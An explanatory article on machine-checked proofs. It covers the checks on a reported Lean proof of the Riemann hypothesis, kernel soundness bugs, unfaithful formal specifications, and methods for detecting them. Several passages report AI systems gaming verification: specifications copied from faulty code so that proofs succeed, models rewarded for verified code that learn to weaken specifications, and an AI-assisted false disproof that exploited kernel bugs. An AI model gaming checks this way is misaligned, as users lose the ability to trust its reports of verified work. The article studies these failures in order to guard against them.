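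A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, endorsed a joint statement on the proof. In the statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they express "full confidence" in the proof and certify both it and the theorem's wording. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also published a log of his own checks. The table combines the checks described by Mint, Head Topics and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

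| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof complete? | Sutherland and dozens of others compiled the library | No errors |
| Is it a proof of the right statement? | Two comparison tools matched the theorem with Mathlib's definition | The statements agree |
| Does it assume anything unproved? | Sutherland listed the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
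| Do other kernels agree? | Sutherland ran nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | All three accepted |

Nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. Lean4lean reached its limit on computation steps in five files, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some checks were still running on November 22, including a recheck of an export of the whole proof by Lean's official kernel, which had already accepted the files one by one.

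The match with Mathlib's definition is important because the definition is older than the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted its wording to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the hypothesis was stated there. Sutherland also examined whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a useful test because an error in the definition might break the equivalence.

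Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that the proof can be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but the programs all take Mathlib's definitions as given, so an error in those definitions would affect them all.

The library also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function, but not for the wider classes of functions to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

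Later criticism was more about the presentation than the logic. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge says his claim of a 250,000-page proof was a joke and describes the Lean code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He has admitted that he does not yet understand all of the argument. Untidy code does not invalidate a proof, but it makes it harder for mathematicians to learn why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has circulated a draft explanation of the methods.

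On November 22, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't mean that the institute doubts the proof.

### A written proof and its Lean version

Readers may assume that checking a result's Lean proof also checks its written proof. OpenAI published both kinds of proof for another of the Clay Institute's problems in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the result is that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the solution breaks down, in finite time. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17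 to formalise and verify it in Lean.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) disputes that the Lean code faithfully translates the paper. Its example is Lemma 8.6, which bounds certain derivatives of an output, given bounds on derivatives of the input. The Lean version assumes a bound on one more derivative of the input to bound the same derivatives of the output, so proving it does not prove the written lemma.

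This criticism does not undermine the Lean theorem, which is still proved if the rest of the Lean proof works with the weaker lemma. The theorem's own statement must still be right. The written lemma could be correct but unverified, or it could contain an error that the Lean proof avoids. The paper also cites ChatGPT as agreeing that the two versions differ, but a specialist would still have to decide whether the written lemma is wrong.

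Understanding AI reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### What a kernel takes on trust

A kernel checks that a term proves a statement under certain axioms and definitions, but someone who receives a Lean proof has several other things to check.

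| Taken on trust | What can go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | A false axiom can prove anything | List the axioms that the theorem depends on |
| Placeholders | `sorry` stands in for a missing proof | The same list shows a dependence on `sorry` |
| Compiled calculations | `native_decide` relies on the compiler being correct | Reject proofs that use it, or review them separately |
| Definitions and statement | The theorem may not mean what its name suggests | Compare it with a trusted statement, and read the definitions |
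| Code in the project | It can interfere with the check | Export the proof and check it in a separate program |
| The kernel | A bug can let a false proof through | Run independent kernels |

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a given theorem depends on. The three standard axioms are that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that related objects can be treated as equal. Most mathematicians accept the principles behind them. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation.

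Searching the files for `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, is less reliable than listing what the theorem depends on. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a collection that has placeholders in a separate directory but none in the main proofs. These placeholders are harmless because that directory holds the challenges for rechecking the proofs. In the main proofs, one placeholder in a minor lemma would leave everything built on that lemma unproved.

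Comparison tools automate the check on the statement. SafeVerify, listed in the Lean package catalogue Reservoir, takes a file of trusted statements and a file of submitted proofs, and checks that the second proves what the first states. Lean's developers recommend a similar tool, called comparator, for checking proofs that may be dishonest. LeanParanoia, also listed in Reservoir, looks for known tricks without a reference file, but its makers warn that it can't guarantee soundness and advise using a comparison tool for critical proofs. Neither kind of tool can check whether the trusted statement is right.

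Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, so compiling a project is not a safe check if its author may be dishonest. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code in a project can spoil verification or destroy files. The organisations that checked the Riemann proof avoided this risk by running their checkers on an export that contains the proof but none of the code that produced it.

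Errors outside the kernel can also mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical proof short enough for a screenshot, with blue marks indicating that Lean had checked it. The proof exploited a fault in a function that splits strings, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The kernel's rules were not at fault, but a user who relied on the marks would have accepted a false proof.

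### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in its kernel. Either bug could make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows.

Patrick Hulin found a flaw that could make Lean accept bad proofs, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the July 22 release notes from Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get bad proofs accepted in simpler ways, and anyone using comparator was safe.

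The other bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof contained no `sorry` and exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on July 28, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

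Comparator did not protect against this bug, according to the notes for that release from Lean (2026). Nanoda, written separately in Rust, did not have the same bug, but it also accepted the false disproof because Kumar's proof exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda as well. The developers therefore advised people who check untrusted proofs to update both programs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found kernel bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

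Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another. Checking a proof with several kernels therefore guards well against accidental errors, because one mistake would have to slip through a different bug in each. It guards less well when someone searches for a proof that every kernel accepts, since Kumar showed that one proof can exploit several bugs. A model that keeps revising a proof until the kernel accepts it is doing the same kind of search, even if nobody intends to cheat.

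Verifying a kernel reduces this risk more directly than adding another unverified one. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a kernel written in Lean, partly so that people can prove it correct in Lean. Mint reports that con-leche and con-ron, two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those guarantees, like those for any verified program, still depend on the specification, the compiler and the machine.

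If someone finds another kernel bug, mathematicians can recheck existing proofs with the repaired kernel. Rechecking the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would take less than half an hour at nanoda's speed.

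## How an encoding departs from the requirement

The formulas used in proofs can differ from the requirement in several ways. These errors have let incorrect programs pass verification and made true theorems unprovable. In one well-known case, a system proved an easier statement than the one mathematicians intended.

### What it means to be faithful

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, write Beh(R) for the behaviour that a requirement R allows and Beh(S) for the behaviour that a specification S allows. The specification is faithful if

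Beh(S) = Beh(R)

For a program that takes an input x and returns y, a behaviour is a pair (x, y). A specification with precondition P and postcondition Q allows the pair if P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y). For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], the sorting requirement allows only [1, 2, 3, 3], so a faithful specification must also allow only that output. If the requirement allows "ann" and "Ann" to come in either order, a faithful specification must allow both orders.

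A specification is too weak if it allows an input-output pair that the requirement forbids, because an incorrect program can then pass verification. It is too strong if it forbids a pair that the requirement allows, because a correct program can then fail. A specification can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. A stricter precondition weakens the specification as a whole, because it exempts more inputs from the postcondition.

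### Kinds of departure

The faithful sorting specification has an order clause, ys[i] ≤ ys[j] for all positions i < j, and a count clause, count(v, ys) = count(v, xs) for every integer v. Each row of the table shows one mistake in encoding this specification.

| Departure | Specification | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Order clause alone | An empty list passes for every input |
| Too strong | ys[i] < ys[j] in the order clause | No result fits a list with a repeated value, so no program passes |
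| Vacuous | Added precondition: xs is not empty, and every item in it is less than xs[0] | xs[0] can't be less than itself, so every program passes |
| Wrong constant | Order clause starts at position 1 instead of 0 | [3, 1, 2, 3] passes |
| Wrong quantifier | ys[i] ≤ ys[j] for some i < j | Returning [3, 1, 3, 2] unchanged passes, but the right result for a one-item list fails |
| Missing context | Unchanged, but the list is a league table and the person wants the highest score first | A program that meets the formula returns the wrong order |
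| Copied from faulty code | count(v, ys) = min(count(v, xs), 1) | `return sorted(set(xs))` passes and `return sorted(xs)` fails |

Some of these labels describe the effect of a mistake and others describe its cause, so more than one can apply to the same specification. For example, the copied specification is also both too weak and too strong.

If no program can meet a specification, every proof fails and someone has to find out why. A specification that is too weak or vacuous is harder to notice because the proof succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look again.

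### When order is the only condition

If the specification requires only that the result be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes verification. So does `return sorted(set(xs))`, which failed only the count clause in the earlier proof attempt.

Adding a clause can rule out the empty list, but each obvious repair leaves another gap. The table adds clauses one at a time and, for the input [3, 1, 3, 2], shows a result that the specification still allows after each addition.

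| Clauses so far | A result still allowed |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | [] or [1, 2, 3] |
| It has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| Every value in it occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1, 1] |
| Every value in the input occurs in it | [1, 1, 2, 3] |
| Each value occurs as often as in the input | Only [1, 2, 3, 3] |

The fourth specification still allows a program to repeat the wrong number, although it sounds complete when read aloud. It requires the result to be in order, have the right length and contain exactly the values in the input.

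Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". It required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result have no duplicates, but an empty result always satisfies both conditions. The specification should also have required that every shared element occur in the result, which means changing one symbol in the first condition, `==>` to `<==>`.

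### Missing, contradictory and mistranslated conditions

In mathematics, the encoding is usually the statement of a theorem. Leaving out part of the conclusion weakens the theorem, while leaving out an assumption strengthens it and may make it false.

*MechGeo* (2026), which describes a system for proving geometry theorems in Lean, found that two of 14 geometry problems in an existing benchmark were false as stated. The system proved the other 12 and constructed counterexamples to these two, showing that each lacked an assumption. It proved both after experts supplied the assumptions. For *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts examined lemmas that models had proposed and automated provers had failed to prove. Many were true. The faulty ones often captured the main idea but left out boundary conditions that mathematicians take for granted.

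A missing assumption is sometimes harmless. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) discuss a linear algebra exercise about a finite-dimensional space V, whose Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The Lean theorem is still true, although they say it needs this condition. The exercise only requires a subspace that complements the null space of a linear map, and the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, guarantees one in any vector space. The Lean theorem is therefore more general than the exercise, but its proof may be harder.

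Contradictory assumptions are a more serious error, because any conclusion follows from them. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, involved the smallest period N of a sequence. The Lean version assumed that no number below N is a period. Zero is below N, and in Lean every sequence trivially has period 0, so the assumptions could never all be true. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a less obvious case, a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals from a reference work on mathematical functions. Its assumptions about the completeness and order of the zeros contradicted each other. Back-translation, which puts a formula into ordinary language for comparison with the original, had not revealed the problem; each assumption could look right when read on its own.

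Other faults arise because a formula can look exactly like the ordinary mathematics it is meant to express but mean something different under the formal language's conventions. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0, and (a − b) + b = a is false whenever a is less than b. Lean also sets 2/0 to 0. A translator who writes "positive integer" as "natural number" includes 0 unless they add a condition to exclude it.

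The requirement itself can also be wrong. One problem in ProverBench, another Lean benchmark, states that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The source swapped x and u. A faithful translation would preserve that error, and the Lean version added another by omitting the definition u = y − 2x.

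### Specifications that follow faulty code

A model that writes a specification for an existing program can take it from the requirement or from the code, and the choice matters if the code is wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,403 short C programs that people had written to solve 500 programming-contest problems. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 incorrect. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro received each program and its requirement without being told whether the program was correct. They wrote specifications in ACSL, a language for annotating C, and Frama-C tried to prove each program against its specification.

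The proof should fail for an incorrect program. A failure doesn't mean the specification is faithful, since the specification might be wrong in some other way or too hard to prove. The researchers therefore ran each program on up to 40 test inputs with the specification as a runtime check, and used the results to label the specification. The table shows the outcomes for the 903 incorrect programs.

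| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification had invalid syntax or types | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Proof failed, specification correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Proof failed, specification wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Proof failed, specification unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Proof succeeded, specification followed the code | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Proof succeeded, specification too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |

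Each of the three models wrote a specification that was judged correct for only about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid ACSL than the other two, but barely more of its specifications were judged correct.

The last two rows contain the false acceptances: 33 for GPT-5.5, 83 for GPT-5.4-mini and 69 for DeepSeek, so α is 0.037, 0.092 and 0.076. On the 500 correct programs, with the same kind of prompt, the proof success rate, β, was 25%, 15% and 16% respectively. A successful proof therefore multiplied the odds that the program was right by about 6.9 for GPT-5.5, 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.0 for DeepSeek. If 60% of programs were right to begin with, 70% of those verified against GPT-5.4-mini's specifications would be right, compared with all of them if the verifier were sound and the specifications faithful.

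Failed proofs are also a major reason the values of α are low. Frama-C rarely completed a proof for a program with a loop, even a correct one. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, it proved 4% of correct programs with loops and 55% of those without. On the 193 incorrect programs without loops, α rises to 0.09 for GPT-5.5, 0.33 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. A better prover could therefore increase the number of false acceptances unless the specifications also improved.

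Specifications that followed the code account for 111 of the 185 false acceptances, but the test-based rule seems a poor way to distinguish them from weak ones. Frama-C had already proved that the program met the specification, so a run of the same program could violate it only in circumstances the proof did not cover, such as an input outside the precondition. A specification that copied the faulty code perfectly would never be violated, so the rule would label it weak. Human labels are better evidence, and in a sample of 150 specifications they also show more that followed the code (48) than were only weak (27).

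A postcondition copied from the code can be easier to prove than one based on the requirement, as one of the study's examples shows. The problem is to count the cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at a time, and a correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the count layer by layer, as the problem does, and Frama-C could not prove that this definition agrees with the formula. The successful proof only compared the formula with itself, so if the program had wrongly returned 2n(n + 1) + 1, a postcondition copied from it would have been just as easy to prove. Across the three models, specifications written from code alone led to proofs for 22.7% of the correct programs, compared with 18.5% when the models also had the requirement.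 The proof success rate is therefore a misleading measure of how well a model writes specifications.

Wang and colleagues then tried a more elaborate procedure. The model first worked out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone, then saw the code and wrote the specification. It revised the specification for up to three rounds, using Frama-C's messages and a model judge that could stop the process even if the proof had failed. For incorrect programs, working from the requirement first barely changed the number of correct specifications across the three models, which rose from 676 to 680. The repair rounds raised the total to 799, or 29.5%.

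GPT-5.5 did not show that improvement. The repair rounds reduced its number of correct specifications from 256 to 251, and its results peaked after one round. Specifications that were wrong, weak or copied from the code did not consistently become rarer. A failed proof prompts the model to change something, but when the code is wrong, the proof should fail and the specification should stay as it is.

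The researchers turned off the models' reasoning mode, so the results may understate what these models can do. Agreement between the test-based labels and human labels was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.51 to 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The rule could not classify 42% of GPT-5.5's valid specifications, partly because they were more complex, and some of those may be correct. The requirements in contest problems are also more precise than those most people write, which probably made the task easier than ordinary work. Even so, reasoning about the code in ordinary language distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones more reliably on a subset of the problems.

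### Defects in published benchmarks

Benchmarks for formal proof contain the same faults, although their makers had more reason than most users to check. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, inspected five randomly chosen successful outputs for each combination of language and data source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language or from a description. When a specification was weak enough to allow a trivial program, the models often wrote one, and it correctly solved the task as stated.

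The sample contained at most about 125 outputs, so the percentages are rough. It also included only successes, and weak specifications are probably more common among these than in the benchmark as a whole because they are easier to satisfy. But the share among successes is the relevant figure for someone who has just received a verified program.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues did a much larger audit of five Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of these included a machine-checked demonstration of an error, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other.

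Neither number is an error rate. The audit covered 10,318 problems in 13 versions of the five benchmarks, and counted a fault again in each version that contained it. Half of the proven findings, 199, concern one version of ProverBench that used axioms, which a prover can cite instead of proving anything. Most of the other findings are warnings, for example that a divisor might be zero. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 proven findings for 5,560 problems. The checks also cannot detect a well-formed theorem that means something different from the original problem. The number of unfaithful statements could therefore be higher or lower than the findings suggest.

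The faults changed the scores of automated provers in both directions. The researchers corrected 20 statements with proven faults. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Other statements were weaker than the problems they came from, and repairing such statements in ProofNet lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can give a plausible score because the errors partly cancel out.

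Mistranslation also affects systems that use proofs to check answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one system, which translated answers into formal statements and accepted only those it could prove, had a precision of 84.5%. About one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, most likely because of mistranslation.

### A proof of an easier problem

In November 2025, Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 in an online collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion among Lean users, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems would first need to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

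Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a version of an Erdős problem that was easier than the one mathematicians had in mind. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key condition, without which the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed the omission until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem and the system found a proof within hours. The proof was valid, but the intended problem remained open.

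Accounts differ on where the fault lay. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it a misformalisation, meaning that the Lean statement was at fault. Alexeev said he believed the Lean statement was faithful to the problem as stated on the website, and Tao traces the omission to Erdős's own papers. If they are right, the encoding matched a written requirement that did not express what Erdős meant. In that case, comparing the formula with the text would not have exposed the problem, which came to light because the proof was surprisingly easy.

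### Why faithfulness cannot be fully proved

At some point a person has to compare a formula with what they want, because proof alone cannot establish that Beh(S) = Beh(R). Someone would first have to write the requirement R as a formula, R′. A proof that S and R′ agree would leave open whether R′ is faithful to R, and writing a third formula would only raise the same question again.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that because requirements are informal and programs are formal, the step from one to the other must also be informal. More broadly, they claimed that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, discussing and reusing its proof, and that nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs about programs. Leslie Lamport replied in a letter that whether a theorem follows from the axioms is not decided by a vote.

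Proof kernels have since strengthened Lamport's position, because a kernel can check a proof that nobody reads, but this does not rebut the argument about informality. Mathematicians who accepted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis relied on a definition that other people had already written, examined and used, which is much like the social process that the 1979 paper describes.

The same paper argued that a proof has value only if the program and its specification have independent origins, and that in practice people adjust each to fit the other. Wang and colleagues measured an example of this in their study, where specifications followed faulty code.

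Smith's 1985 paper, discussed earlier, examined the gap between a system's model and the world. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. Suppose the specification had required an alarm for radar echoes of a certain kind, with no exception for the moon. Software that provably met it would have raised the same false alarm. Missing context like this is hard to guard against because the person writing the specification has to think of the moon first.

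Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract program, but that what happens when a physical machine runs it is an empirical question. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, treated this as a case of a general problem in applied mathematics, which is that a proof about a model does not establish how well the model fits the thing itself. Fetzer's point is correct, but it is not a reason to give up on proofs, since engineers who calculate the load on a bridge face the same difficulty and still find the calculation worth doing.

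When a requirement is informal, no one can completely prove that a specification is faithful to it, but parts of the question can still be formal. If the requirement is to implement a published algorithm or reproduce the results of an older program, most of it is already precise. One can also prove that some input satisfies the precondition, or that the specification has a consequence the person expects. For example, a sorting specification should imply that a list already in order comes back unchanged. Requiring only that the output be in order does not imply this, because the program could then return an empty list.

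### Reading the specification instead of the code

Given a proof that a sorting program meets its specification, a reader can judge whether the program is right by reading the order clause and the count clause, instead of following its loops and indices for every kind of list. The clauses stay the same however complicated the program is, and a faster replacement needs a new proof but not a new specification.

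The text people must read is usually shorter than the code, but not always. The sorting specification is longer than `return sorted(xs)`. De Millo and colleagues objected that the specification of a real compiler or operating system fills volumes that nobody believes to be complete. The Signal project has 26,000 lines that readers must trust, and these take a long time to read. A specification can also be short because it requires little, as with SafeJIT, whose theorem establishes only that the engine never crashes.

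A short specification can still be hard to judge. Errors such as an omission or a wrong constant (1 instead of 0, for example) don't make it any longer. "The result is in order" is a true and relevant statement about sorting, but it doesn't cover repeated values. To notice this, a reader has to start from the requirement and work out what else it includes.

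## Checking that an encoding is faithful

Nobody can prove that a formula matches an informal requirement, but several procedures can reveal that it doesn't. It makes sense to start with the automated ones that need little compute and to have a person read the formula last, when the obvious faults are gone.

A contract from the benchmark by Amster and colleagues shows how the procedures differ. (A contract is the precondition and postcondition attached to a piece of code.) The requirement is to remove the front element of an array and return what remains. The Dafny contract, for a method called `remove_front`, has the precondition that the array `a` is not empty. Its postcondition describes the result, `c`:

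```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

A Dafny range excludes its upper bound, so `a[0..a.Length - 1]` is every element except the last. The contract should have used `a[1..]`, which is every element except the first. The contract as written lets a program that removes the wrong element pass verification.

### Ruling out a vacuous specification

A user can start by running a solver to check whether any input satisfies the precondition. If none does, every program passes. The solver can also check whether every input that satisfies the precondition has a result that satisfies the postcondition. If one doesn't, no program that always finishes can pass. For a theorem, the equivalent of the first check is to try to prove a contradiction from the assumptions.

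The second question can be hard for a solver to answer because it concerns every input. A simpler substitute is to test one input with a known correct result. If the pair satisfies both conditions, the specification is not vacuous and can be met for that input. The `remove_front` contract passes this test with the input [5] and the result [].

Researchers in model checking, which automatically explores a system's possible states, have long looked for properties that are true for the wrong reason. For example, "every request gets a reply" is true of a system that never receives a request.

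This test catches contradictions and little else. A sorting specification whose precondition excludes lists with repeated values would pass, because many lists satisfy it.

### Running a specification on examples

A specification can be tested much like a program, using cases whose answers are already known. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of case.

| Case | A faithful specification | If the specification does the opposite |
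|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accepts it | A program can be wrong on this input and still pass |
| Invalid input | Rejects it | A right program may fail on an input it never has to handle |
| Right result for a valid input | Accepts it | A right program fails |
| Wrong result for a valid input | Rejects it | A wrong program can pass |

For `remove_front`, the input [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2]. The contract rejects [1, 2] and accepts [3, 1], so either case exposes the fault. Neither a one-item array nor [4, 4, 4] would expose it, because removing the first or last item gives the same result when all the items are equal.

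Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications that models wrote for Verus, covering 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The test cases came from the site's official tests and from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants write to break each other's programs. A specification is a logical formula and doesn't normally run, so the evaluator first used Verus to try to prove that the formula accepted or rejected each case. If neither could be proved, the evaluator translated the formula into ordinary Rust code and ran it.

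Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every case for 77.8% of problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Without the cases that a specification should reject, these figures would have been 82.4%, 76.6% and 58.7%. Testing only on cases that a specification should accept will therefore miss many specifications that are too permissive.

One problem is to split the numbers in a range into pairs with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6. Another problem is to find the best of several possible rectangles. The same model defined a formula for comparing rectangles but never used it, an omission that a quick reader could easily miss.

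Misunderstanding the task did not usually cause these errors. Of the 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and its ordinary Python code could also be tested, it solved 153 in Python. Its success at writing specifications also varied between attempts. Over three runs, at least one specification passed for 75.6% of problems, but all three passed for only 34.8%.

The researchers also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, excluding those that did not compile. It accepted 49 of the 191 that had failed a test and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed them all. Measured against the tests, α was 0.26 and β was 0.92. This was a self-check, so a different model might have caught more of the faulty specifications. Some of the 26 rejections may also have been correct, since a specification can pass every test and still be wrong.

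Scores fell sharply with the first few cases of each kind and had nearly levelled off by 25 to 50 cases. More cases from the same sources would therefore reveal little more, but the specifications could still contain errors that no contestant thought to test for.

Yang and colleagues tested specifications in Rocq by proof instead of execution. Each problem had an average of 756 right pairs and ten wrong ones, taken from altered versions of the reference program. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's specifications passed for 46 of 164 problems, although some may have failed because the proofs were difficult. For each wrong pair, a model first judges whether the specification accepts it, and attempts a proof only if the answer is yes. The test can therefore miss a specification that is too permissive if the model wrongly judges that it rejects the pair.

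### Trying to pass without doing the work

A user who has no wrong results to test can try to write a program that meets the specification without doing the task. Programs that return an empty list, a constant or the unchanged input are good first attempts. If the verifier accepts such a program, the specification is almost certainly too weak. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets the order-only sorting specification.

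AlphaVerus, a 2024 system that generates verified Rust programs, includes a step of this kind. Amster and colleagues explain that without it, a model rewarded for verified code will learn to weaken the specification.

In mathematics, a similar warning sign is a proof that is too easy. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam problem that asks for a proof that a sequence is arithmetic, meaning that each term exceeds the one before by the same amount. The Lean translation assumed that the sequence was arithmetic, so the proof only had to repeat the assumption.

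This method can only show that a specification is too weak, and only a successful attempt to exploit the specification is informative. No shortcut works for `remove_front` because its contract allows exactly one result for each input. The obvious attempts also fail against the sorting specification that requires order, the right length and the right set of values. A program can exploit that specification by finding the distinct values, sorting them and repeating the wrong one, but this takes about as much work as sorting the list.

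### Repairing one requirement at a time

A failed test shows that a specification is wrong, but not which part to change. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, address this with a method called VeriSpecGen:

1. A model splits the task description into separate requirements, each of which a test can check.
2. It writes tests for each requirement, including invalid inputs and wrong results, and records which requirement each test belongs to.
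3. It writes a Lean specification, and Lean tries to prove that the specification gives the right verdict on each test.
4. When a test fails, the model receives the requirement linked to it and rewrites the corresponding clause.
5. Once every test passes, the model writes new tests designed to break the specification, and returns to step 4 if any succeed.

One example is a program that finds the most frequent item in a list, with a rule for ties. An early specification accepted 2 as the output for [1, 2], which the rule excludes. That test checked the tie-breaking requirement, so the model changed only the clause for that requirement.

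The table gives the percentage of specifications that passed on the Verina benchmark, whose own tests VeriSpecGen never saw.

| Procedure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification once | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| Revise it after self-checks | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Revise it after tests, without separate requirements | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| VeriSpecGen without step 5 | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

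Self-checks and undirected tests helped the stronger model but made the weaker one worse. Splitting up the requirements brought most of the remaining improvement for both models.

A model wrote the program that produced the expected results in this experiment. If that program and the specification contain the same misreading, the tests will not catch it. A requirement missing from the list in step 1 has no tests of its own, although the attempts to break the specification may still expose the gap by chance.

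### Comparing with a reference

If a trusted specification already exists, a prover can check whether the new one is equivalent to it. One half of the proof shows that the new specification is not too weak, and the other half shows that it is not too strong. For `remove_front`, a solver comparing the contract with one that uses `a[1..]` could return the input array [1, 2] as a counterexample, because the contract allows only [1] as the result, while the version with `a[1..]` allows only [2].

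Proving that an encoding is equivalent to a reference specification is the strongest check available, and it covers every input. But the reference must itself be faithful, and two correct specifications can be hard to prove equivalent when they express the same thing differently, so some benchmarks use tests when the proof fails. References also tend to exist only for published standards, older versions of a program and well-known mathematics, and most people who ask a model for a specification do so because they don't have one.

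Without a reference, a model can still answer the same two questions. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of a Lean version of a textbook, has a model judge whether the Lean statement implies the textbook's and whether the textbook's implies the Lean one. If both implications hold, the Lean statement scores 3, the maximum. A strictly stronger statement scores 2, and one that does not imply the textbook's normally scores 1. Answering both questions before scoring makes the model look for errors in both directions, but its answers are still only a model's opinion.

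### Translating back into English

A judge given a requirement and a formula together may read the requirement's meaning into the formula. After reading "sort a list", for example, it is primed to interpret the formula as a description of sorting. Amster and colleagues built a tool called claimcheck to avoid this. One model, given the formula but not the requirement, translates the formula into plain English. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement, without access to the formula.

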